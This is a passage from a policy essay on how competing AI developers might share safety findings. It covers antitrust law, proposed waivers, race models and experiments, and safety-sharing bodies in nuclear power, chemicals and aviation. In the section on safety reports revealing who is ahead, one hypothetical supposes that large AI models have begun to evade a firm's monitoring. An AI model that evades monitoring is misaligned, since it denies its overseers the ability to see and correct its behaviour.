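Only the first difference was statistically significant. It corresponds to a rise from 8% to 18% in the share of the possible profit that sellers captured in the second market. Hinloopen and colleagues think sellers were reciprocating, by competing less hard against a rival who had just cooperated. In support of this, the effect was absent among people who cared little about others' earnings. Prices in the second market were also no higher than usual when the agreement in the first was not binding. When sellers faced a different rival in the second market, the price was 54.12, not clearly different from the result either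 with or without agreements.

There are more than two AI developers, and they deal with the same few rivals year after year. The experiment found no clear spillover among three sellers or in lasting pairs, which is fairly reassuring. But the lasting pairs had already reached high prices without help, so an agreement could add less. The legal cooperation was also about prices rather than research. Hinloopen and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a 2008 experiment by Sigrid Suetens in which binding agreements on research spending brought prices nearer to the collusive level. They also note that studies of real research joint ventures have found similar effects.

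### Whether a recorded contract is safer

Supporters of an information market can argue that a sale is easier to police than a conversation. The contract records what changes hands, an authority can read it years later, and firm A can sell firm B a finding without all four firms meeting. The results from Hinloopen and colleagues complicate this argument, because the binding agreements were the ones that spilled over into collusion.

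A contract's terms can also raise prices. In the earlier market, where the price is 100 minus total output, suppose both firms have a cost of 25 per unit. They make 25 units each and charge 50. Then each sells the other a safety finding for a royalty of 18.75 on every unit the buyer sells. The payments cancel out, but each firm now treats an extra unit as costing 43.75. Each cuts its output to 18.75 units, and the price rises to 62.50, the same price a monopolist would charge. A single flat fee avoids this because it does not change the cost of an extra unit. A regulator could therefore allow flat fees for safety findings and examine royalties closely.

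Records can also help firms watch one another. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), by BIAC, the body that represents business at the OECD, describes the US Justice Department's 2023 case against Agri Stats, a company that supplied benchmarking reports to meat and poultry processors. The department argued that the reports by themselves harmed competition. A settlement proposed in May 2026 would require the company to change its practices.

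The minutes of a meeting don't show what people said outside it. BIAC recounts that executives in the lysine and citric acid cartels used legitimate trade association meetings as cover for side conversations in which they fixed prices. European detergent makers began to collude around a genuine sustainability initiative. BIAC recommends lawyers at sensitive meetings, written agendas and an independent chair. For a safety exchange, sending engineers who have no say over prices or release dates would probably help more, since they have less to offer a cartel.

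### What the law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, so defendants can't excuse them by pointing to good motives or results. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Sharing a jailbreak or a test method would almost certainly come under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models looks more like a restriction of output. Individuals who violate the law can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

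In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that anyone who thinks competition itself threatens safety must take that argument to Congress. Courts would give the same answer to AI developers who agreed among themselves to slow down because racing is dangerous.

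The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection but no exemption. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to a genuine joint venture, and it limits private damages to actual losses if the members notify the authorities. It does not cover exchanges of price or cost data that the research doesn't need, or most restrictions on what else a member may research. Four developers could use it for a shared testing laboratory, but it would help little with a joint slowdown.

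The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further. It exempts private firms from antitrust law when they exchange signs of cyber threats, or ways to defend against them, for a cybersecurity purpose, but it does not permit price-fixing. The Act lapsed in September 2025. Congress then revived it temporarily, and firms can't assume that Congress will keep extending it. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary of a bill, still described cyber threat-sharing as legal under current law, but added that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection.

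Firms also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department withdrew its safe harbours for information exchange in 2023. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, complains that the antitrust agencies then withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines.

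European law is at least as strict about meetings. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a single meeting about future conduct can break the rules, and that exchanging sensitive commercial information can break them even without proof that it affected the market. A firm that stays silent during a collusive discussion may be liable unless it publicly distances itself, a rule consistent with the effect of open refusals in Andres and Bruttel's experiment. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that bring technical progress, provided consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary and real competition remains. But the 2023 guidelines give no safe harbour for information exchange.

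### The dispute over a waiver

Legal risk effectively adds to *d*. A firm with a *d* of 0.5 gives its finding away, but if it expects 0.6 in legal costs from each transfer, the total is 1.1 and it keeps the finding to itself. An article in Lawfare argues that the perception of risk alone can deter cautious companies, even where a court would probably find nothing wrong. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) makes a similar case for the bill, which Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in the Senate in July 2026.

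The bill would give developers an affirmative defence, which a company must raise and prove once it is sued. The defence would apply to good-faith collaboration limited to specified risks, including loss of control over AI systems and cyber or biological threats. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would also cover limited joint delays or restrictions, require written notice to the Justice Department, and let courts stop conduct that harms competition. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, however, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as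 slim.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. Both may be right. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks Lehane described appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow down. Existing law has room for safety cooperation but much less for such an agreement.

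Antitrust officials mostly side with Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, invited laboratories to discuss their concerns. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Mondaq points out that the statement offers a model for sharing information about vulnerabilities but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates.

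Asking for permission has already created legal risk. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. Public support for the same idea does not by itself prove an agreement, but a company's lawyers may now advise it to say less. The legal question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

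Critics also suspect the largest developers of seeking protection from competition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the industry's biggest firms. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

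A slowdown that bound only the leaders would do little to protect them from competition, because everyone else could catch up. The charge that they are protecting themselves is stronger if they also help write rules that bind the whole industry, since they could choose tests they can afford and a newcomer can't. It also applies to a closed exchange of findings. If four developers share everything and a fifth stays outside, the fifth has to discover for itself what the others already know, and customers may avoid it as less safe.

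Open membership would answer much of that complaint. The European Commission investigated an insurance claims database run by Insurance Ireland, a trade association. It let the data pooling continue but accepted commitments to make access transparent and non-discriminatory. A safety exchange could likewise admit any developer on the same terms. Members would lose some of their advantage, but an accident at the fifth firm could hurt them too.

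## Does sharing reduce the harm, or do firms spend the gain on speed?

An exchange of safety findings can be lawful and open to every developer and still do little to prevent accidents. A firm that receives a fix may use it to launch sooner. It may also cut its own safety research because it expects to receive other firms' findings. A safety report can also show rivals how far ahead its sender is, which may make them race harder.

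### Taking more risk with a safer system

When safer equipment leads people to take bigger risks, economists call it "risk compensation". Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that the extra deaths offset the lives the equipment saved. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found no significant evidence that wearing seat belts made drivers careless.

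In the four-firm example, cutting one firm's accident chance by one percentage point is worth 2 to the four firms together. When *d* is 2.5, a transfer that cuts B's chance by 2 points gains them 4 and costs 2.5, for a joint gain of 1.5. If B then takes extra risks that add back 0.75 points, the remaining cut of 1.25 points is worth only 2.5, which leaves no joint gain, not counting whatever B earns by moving faster. Outsiders are still better off by 2.5. The firms may therefore lose their reason to share long before sharing stops protecting the public.

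B has too little reason to limit risk. With an extra point of risk, B loses 0.5, the other three firms lose 1.5 in total, and outsiders lose 2. B will accept that point if it can earn 0.6 by doing so, even though everyone else loses 3.5.

A shared finding strengthens this temptation if it makes hurrying less risky. A test that catches the mistakes people make when they rush does this, because it lets B go faster for the same risk. A warning about a faulty seal removes a fixed danger, but once B has replaced the seal, hurrying is as risky as it was before, so B has no new reason to hurry. Firms are therefore more likely to speed up after receiving a method than after receiving a warning.

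Gan's model of racing AI laboratories gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, while safety research steadily makes every later model less dangerous. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept to their old pace, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger left, another month of delay removes less of it, so the laboratories raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the higher productivities Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

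If those percentages held for the four firms, B would give back between 0.52 and 0.68 of its 2 points, just short of the 0.75 that wipes out the joint gain at a *d* of 2.5. The highest *d* at which sharing benefits the group would fall from 4 to between 2.6 and 3. The comparison is rough because more productive research is not quite the same as a rival's finding. In Gan's model, more safety work helps even when the laboratories react strongly. If all of them had to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, they would put all the rest into capability research, but the chance of a catastrophe would still fall to about 54%.

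Selling findings would not solve this problem, because a firm that buys a finding can use it to go faster as easily as one that gets it free. Money would help more if it changed what a firm gains by winning the race. If the commercial prize went to one of Gan's three laboratories at random, whatever their speed, each would cut capability research to 0.33% of its computing power and the chance of a catastrophe would be 12%. Talk would help if it led to an enforceable limit on pace, but antitrust law treats that kind of agreement most harshly. The results depend most on how much a head start is assumed to improve a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. Halving that advantage lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

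### If one firm slows down

A firm might instead slow down alone and hope that its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves only about 27% of what a common rule would. When one of three laboratories slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan's main calculation sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown by one laboratory does not change its rivals' speed, although a large one makes them slow somewhat.

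Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful. According to a summary by UChicago Harris, where Bueno de Mesquita teaches, a company that convincingly commits to more safety work and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Unverified statements about caution would not convince competitors, but a forum could help if its members let inspectors check the pace they had promised.

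Competition can also push firms towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice loses its agency money and damages its reputation. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer such mistakes lowers its costs and wins business from the others. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. A better payment would directly help correct this.

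Tsoy's result depends on each agency bearing the consequences of its own mistakes, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. But it does suggest that an agency would probably do less safety training if it had to share that training with its rivals, because it would no longer gain an edge from it.

### What people did in a race

Models of racing assume that people respond to competition as the mathematics predicts. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this assumption in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs as rival companies.

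In each round, the two players in a pair chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

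A winner could still lose everything earned in the race through a setback. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum risk set for that treatment, so a winner who chose unsafe half the time faced half the maximum risk. Losers faced no setback. After every round, players saw what their rival had chosen and how far each had gone.

The expected earnings in the table follow from these rules and assume a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules. The last column shows what players did from the second round on.

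| Maximum risk of a setback | Each player's expected points if both are always safe | If both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair stood to gain a great deal by staying safe together, yet players chose the unsafe option more than half the time. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those who liked gambling would take more risks in the race, but they found neither effect.

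The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. Players in it chose unsafe more often, although a caption in the paper wrongly gives the opposite result. The difference may be partly due to who took part, since 69% of the players in that treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the treatment with a maximum of 60% and 43% in the one with a maximum of 90%. The difference was not statistically significant in the analysis that accounted for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players.

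The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. In the main analysis of 338 people, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The estimate was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

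The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only one of the four main versions of the analysis that included race position showed a significant effect, and it applied when both players had been safe in the previous round. In that case, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each extra step a player was behind. After making an unsafe choice, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely than those behind to make another. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

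The players could not talk or pay each other, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people race, but it did not directly test sharing findings or a harm that all firms bear. Still, if players do copy a rival's last move, talking could help a pair start safely, provided each can see whether the other keeps to what they agreed. A second experiment with the same rules and a chat before the first round would test that cheaply.

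### When a safety report shows who is ahead

Fernández Domingos and Han showed every player the state of the race. Real firms often have to guess at it, and safety reports give them clues. If firm A warns that models above a certain size have begun to evade its monitoring, its rivals learn that A has trained a model that large.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave reason to worry about this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, a race between bitter enough rivals becomes more dangerous if they know one another's capabilities. But the competitor with the best performance always wins in the model, so even a tiny advantage is decisive.

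Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a model where two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each state starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise a disaster strikes both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 after a disaster, so η measures how much a state minds losing.

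When luck plays no part, the model reproduces the earlier result. If each state knows the other's capability, the leader chooses safety equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets the leader be perfectly safe, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance. Disaster is therefore most likely when two rivals are close and know it.

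When luck matters more, cutting safety gives a firm less of an advantage, and even close rivals become careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure the role of luck with a number they call decisiveness. At 0 the race is a coin toss, and at 6 a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning. In their main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race riskier than secrecy does when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below 6.

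Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a state that wrongly believes it is behind may rush. In the late 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles and hurried to build their own. By the time they discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate information can also make a state speed up, as it did when the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. These few cases, which Emery-Xu and colleagues chose as illustrations, can't test the model.

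Learning that a rival is far ahead might not make every competitor more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe on states racing for risky technologies, a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor waits until it has caught up before using the technology. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

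In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively favour revealing capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. If a small lead is likely to settle the market, it is safer for the four firms to trade through a broker that passes on a fix without naming its source than to talk at a meeting where engineers describe their latest system. If much still depends on luck, the openness of a forum may itself reduce the danger.

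Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. A firm that merely reveals it is ahead gets none of this benefit. Gan notes that real publication falls short of the full effect because laboratories delay it and keep some work private, and because foreign rivals read it too.

### When every firm waits for another's research

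The analysis so far has assumed that the findings already exist, but somebody has to pay for the research. Suppose any of the four firms could make the same discovery by spending 0.8. The discovery would cut the accident chance of any firm using it by 2 points, and giving it away would cost nothing. Without sharing, each firm does the research, because the improvement in its own safety is worth 1, more than the 0.8 it spends. With sharing, one discovery serves all four, and each firm would rather another paid for it.

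If the firms decide separately, in equilibrium each does the research with a probability of about 42%. About 12% of the time, none of the four does it. On average, the firms are exactly as well off as they were without sharing, and outsiders are worse off.

Sharing can reduce cheap research, but it can also make expensive research possible. If the discovery costs 2, a firm that can't share it will never look for it. With sharing, the firm that makes the discovery gains 4, because all four firms become safer, and at least one firm makes it about 60% of the time.

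Talk solves this problem better than it solves most of the others. If the firms agree that A will do the research, even cheap talk is enough, because A gains 4 by doing it and nothing if nobody does. This holds only while A loses little by disclosing what it finds. At a *d* of 2.5, A would lose 7.5 by giving its discovery to three rivals, and agreeing on who does the research would not make it share the result. When *d* is low enough for a sale, the price would cover A's loss from sharing and also reward it for the discovery.

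Economists have studied the same problem in computer security. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003) modelled firms that share what they know about attacks, and found that each firm then spends less on its own security. Security can rise or fall, depending on whether the shared knowledge makes up for the lower spending. The firms save money in either case, so lower spending alone doesn't show that sharing has failed. But unless something rewards firms for sharing, each tries to use the others' knowledge without sharing its own.

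Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) reached a more encouraging result with different assumptions. In their model, better security also attracts customers, and sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Rivals may therefore be less likely to cut their safety research if buyers notice and reward safety.

Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, simulated a problem closer to a shared disaster. Groups of eight avoid a possible loss only if enough members contribute, but members don't start out knowing how many that is. Contributing costs a member 10% of its wealth, and in the main version a member can pay 1% to find out the required number. Over time, members copy the strategies that do best.

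Groups were more likely to succeed when information was cheap. When it cost as much as a contribution, few members bought it and groups did worse than if it had not been for sale. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that the information is never worth more to a member than the cost of contributing, because it can only improve the decision whether to contribute.

When buyers shared what they had learned, groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk. The researchers then placed 100 members on a network where informed members could pass what they knew to their neighbours. This sharing raised the success rate, but in some versions it also greatly reduced the number who paid for information. At low levels of risk, buyers earned less than the members who relied on them, so a payment to buyers would be most useful there. At higher levels, buyers could earn more than the others, because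 members who waited for news sometimes heard nothing and failed to contribute.

Having fewer buyers mattered most when somebody spread false reports. Each buyer was a source of accurate information, so false reports travelled further when there were fewer buyers. False reports from the best-connected members did up to three times as much damage as those from members chosen at random. Honest mistakes in passing on information did little harm. A safety forum could have the same weakness if most members stopped running their own tests, since few would be able to notice that a recommended fix did not work.

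The simulation leaves out competition. Buyers lose nothing by informing others, so *d* is zero, and nobody earns more by learning first. The simulation's good results for free sharing therefore apply best to pre-competitive findings.

Firms can also wait to learn from one another's experience. A developer that hears in detail what went wrong with a rival's new system can launch later and avoid the same mistake. Better incident reports make this kind of waiting more worthwhile, and it reduces harm. Waiting for another firm to run an expensive safety test is more worrying, because the test may come late or never. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris showed in 1999 that people who can learn from one another's trials run fewer of them than would be best for the group, although the hope of encouraging others to experiment gives each some reason to go first. The four firms could take turns running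 the tests, or pay whoever runs them. But if a few months' delay would make a firm lose its place in the race, firms may launch without waiting for the results.

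## Do laboratory results hold for real firms in hazardous industries?

Sceptics doubt that experiments on talk and trade are any guide to how firms behave, because most of them used students who played for small sums and whose dealings ended with the experiment. A firm deciding whether to share a safety finding must satisfy its lawyers and shareholders, and it may still be dealing with the same rivals in twenty years.

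The use of students as subjects may matter less than the differences in setting between the laboratory and real firms. In 2015 Guillaume Fréchette reviewed thirteen economic experiments that had tested both students and professionals, and found that the two groups mostly led to the same conclusions. The table lists the main differences in setting and the direction in which each should push the result. These directions are inferences, and nobody has measured the size of the effects.

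| Outside the laboratory | Likely effect on talk | Likely effect on trade |
|---|---|---|
| Far more money is at stake | Goodwill counts for less | A price counts for more |
| Lawyers and executives can overrule whoever made a promise | Weaker | Slower deals, though courts enforce them |
| The same firms deal with one another for decades | Stronger | Sellers guard their reputations |
| Firms can hide what they have found | Weaker | Fewer findings come up for sale |
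| Firms can hire inspectors, insurers and brokers | Stronger | Stronger |
| A disaster can bring a crackdown on the whole industry | Stronger | Buyers will pay more for a fix |

*Making sense of inter-organizational ‘safe spaces’ in business regulation* (Etienne, 2015) draws on about 60 interviews with safety managers, trade associations and regulators in the British and French chemical and oil industries. Many interviewees said that, as engineers, they would want to tell their peers everything, but that lawyers worried about reputation held them back. Rivalry also limited what firms shared. One safety manager at a chemical company would discuss the lessons of an incident but not how the company had solved the problem. Experiments give another reason to expect less goodwill from firms. Tim Wildschut and colleagues pooled many of them in 2003 and found that groups compete harder against each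 other than individuals do.

Some of these differences should make sharing easier for real firms and others harder, so the best check is to look at industries where firms already share safety information. But those industries' arrangements were not assigned at random. Firms usually began to share after a disaster, which often brought new rules and new managers as well, so the effect of sharing is hard to isolate.

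### Nuclear power: talk with a price behind it

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. One chief executive told the others that each operator was a hostage of every other, as Taylor and Wolak (2012) recount in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*. A second accident might have closed every reactor in the country, because electricity can come from other fuels.

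The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked in 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each nuclear site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the site. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 operators in private and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a site that got a 5 had to shut down.

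Poor grades also cost operators money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage and lost output at their own plants. The insurer may look at the grades and charges the better sites less. An operator that left INPO would have to find equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover, and by 2010 none had left.

Insurance like this could in principle also encourage firms to trade safety information. Suppose the firms in the four-firm example own an insurer that pays each of them 50 after an accident at any of them, and that charges each firm for the full 200 its own accidents would cost the group. Cutting B's accident chance by 2 percentage points then saves B 4 in premiums, so B would pay up to 4 for A's finding instead of 1. A would sell for anything above *d*, because it no longer loses anything when B has an accident. The two firms could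 therefore agree on a sale at any *d* up to 4, without a sharing agreement among all four. This works only if the insurer can tell how risky each firm is, which INPO's inspections help to show. But the real insurer covers only an operator's own losses, so its premiums don't make the operator pay for the harm its accidents do to others.

Insurance alone had not been enough. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island. That insurance was part of a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, traces back to the 1950s. From 1975 the law also made all operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. But they would pay only after the accident, and they set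 up no serious system of mutual inspection until one happened. Trout concludes that insurers owned by their customers handle shared risks better than ordinary insurers do. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the argument.

INPO originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry, but nervous chief executives made its inspectors so tactful that the reports became vague. According to Taylor and Wolak, it then began to send each report only to the plant's owner, and a later head of INPO credited the change with more candid discussion. The theory of cheap talk predicts this kind of vagueness, and INPO reduced it by narrowing the audience.

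INPO has forced change at least once. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO needed the regulator to close the plant because it had no legal power to do so itself.

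The industry's record improved, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by Paul David and colleagues, who found that unplanned outages became less likely after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants previously most prone to them. Outages are not accidents, although the two can have the same causes. Over the same period, the NRC changed its oversight, a few large companies took over many of the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. INPO's own index of plant performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004, but this is weaker evidence because INPO was assessing its own members. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's then chief executive said its reviews had drawn on some 13,000 experts, which shows effort rather than results.

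Sharing safety information doesn't help if the firms that receive a warning fail to act on it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, called it the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. A task force concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Filters had been clogging with acid and rust particles, and staff had missed what this meant.

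Nuclear operators also had less to lose by sharing than most firms do. Many sold electricity in their own territory at a regulated price, so they lost few customers by helping another operator, and *d* was close to zero. In the late 1990s, some states made plants compete in wholesale markets, where a reactor that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run can occasionally earn thousands. That might tempt an owner to keep running a plant that needs repair. In 2014, Catherine Hausman compared plants that had moved to the new system with plants that hadn't and found no sign that safety had got worse. Her results suggest that operators can compete without neglecting safety, though she did not test whether they shared less.

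### The same firms under weaker oversight

Chemical companies launched a similar programme, Responsible Care, in 1985, after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow common codes, and their representatives met to discuss incidents. For a long time no outside inspections or insurance terms backed up these promises, so the programme is a closer test of talk alone than INPO is. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members were cleaning up more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. But firms chose whether to join, and dirtier ones may have had more reason to do so to improve their reputations.

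The offshore oil industry relied on the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbyist, for safety standards. Industry officials told the National Commission that these standards had become ones almost every operator could easily meet. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture.

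Coal ash offers another comparison. Electric utilities persuaded the federal government to let them manage this waste under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of it. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors that INPO inspected. These comparisons aren't experiments, since drilling conditions vary and people fear coal ash less than radiation. But because the same companies operated in both settings, the differences can't be explained by one setting having more careless firms.

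A regulator can also get more information by pressing for it than by promising secrecy. Etienne compared two French regions with similar numbers of high-hazard sites. In Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, local inspectors pushed firms to report, and the region published incidents with identifying details. From 1996 to 2001, the national database listed 109 incidents there and 147 in Nord-Pas-de-Calais. From 2002 to 2013, it listed 739 in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur and 418 in Nord-Pas-de-Calais. Etienne thinks the pressure worked, though the region may just have had more incidents. In Britain, regulators promised firms full secrecy and got reports no more detailed.

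INPO may soon work beside a weaker regulator. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) reported in March that the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, which would leave more of the checking to the industry. An NRC employee told her that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

### Aviation: separating the report from the punishment

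In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent safety reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA can't punish them, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, pays for the system and normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the person reports it within ten days. This waiver gives people an incentive to report. NASA has received about two million reports, which is strong evidence that people participate.

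Since 2007, airlines have pooled data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. They send flight recordings and staff reports to MITRE, a non-profit, which lets each airline compare itself with the industry without seeing any rival's figures. Airlines that contribute can see their own weaknesses more clearly, and the programme's agreements bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using the data to punish them.

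It's less clear how many accidents this has prevented. A joint team of airlines, manufacturers and government says its work helped cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but airlines began to pool data only near the end of that period. Much of the improvement in airline safety came even earlier. The National Commission notes that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. Better engines, radar and training explain a good deal of that decline.

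Aviation has also failed to act on shared information. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had records of helicopters and airliners coming too close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

Companies may also find it hard to follow aviation's example, because its best-known scheme collects reports from individuals. Etienne found that such schemes have lasted in several industries, but that forums between companies tend to be fragile. A pilot who reports a mistake can avoid a penalty and gives competitors nothing of value, whereas a company that reports one may harm itself and its market position. Studies of immunity for companies have found that some companies respond by releasing partial, carefully managed information.

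### Cybersecurity: a forum and a market side by side

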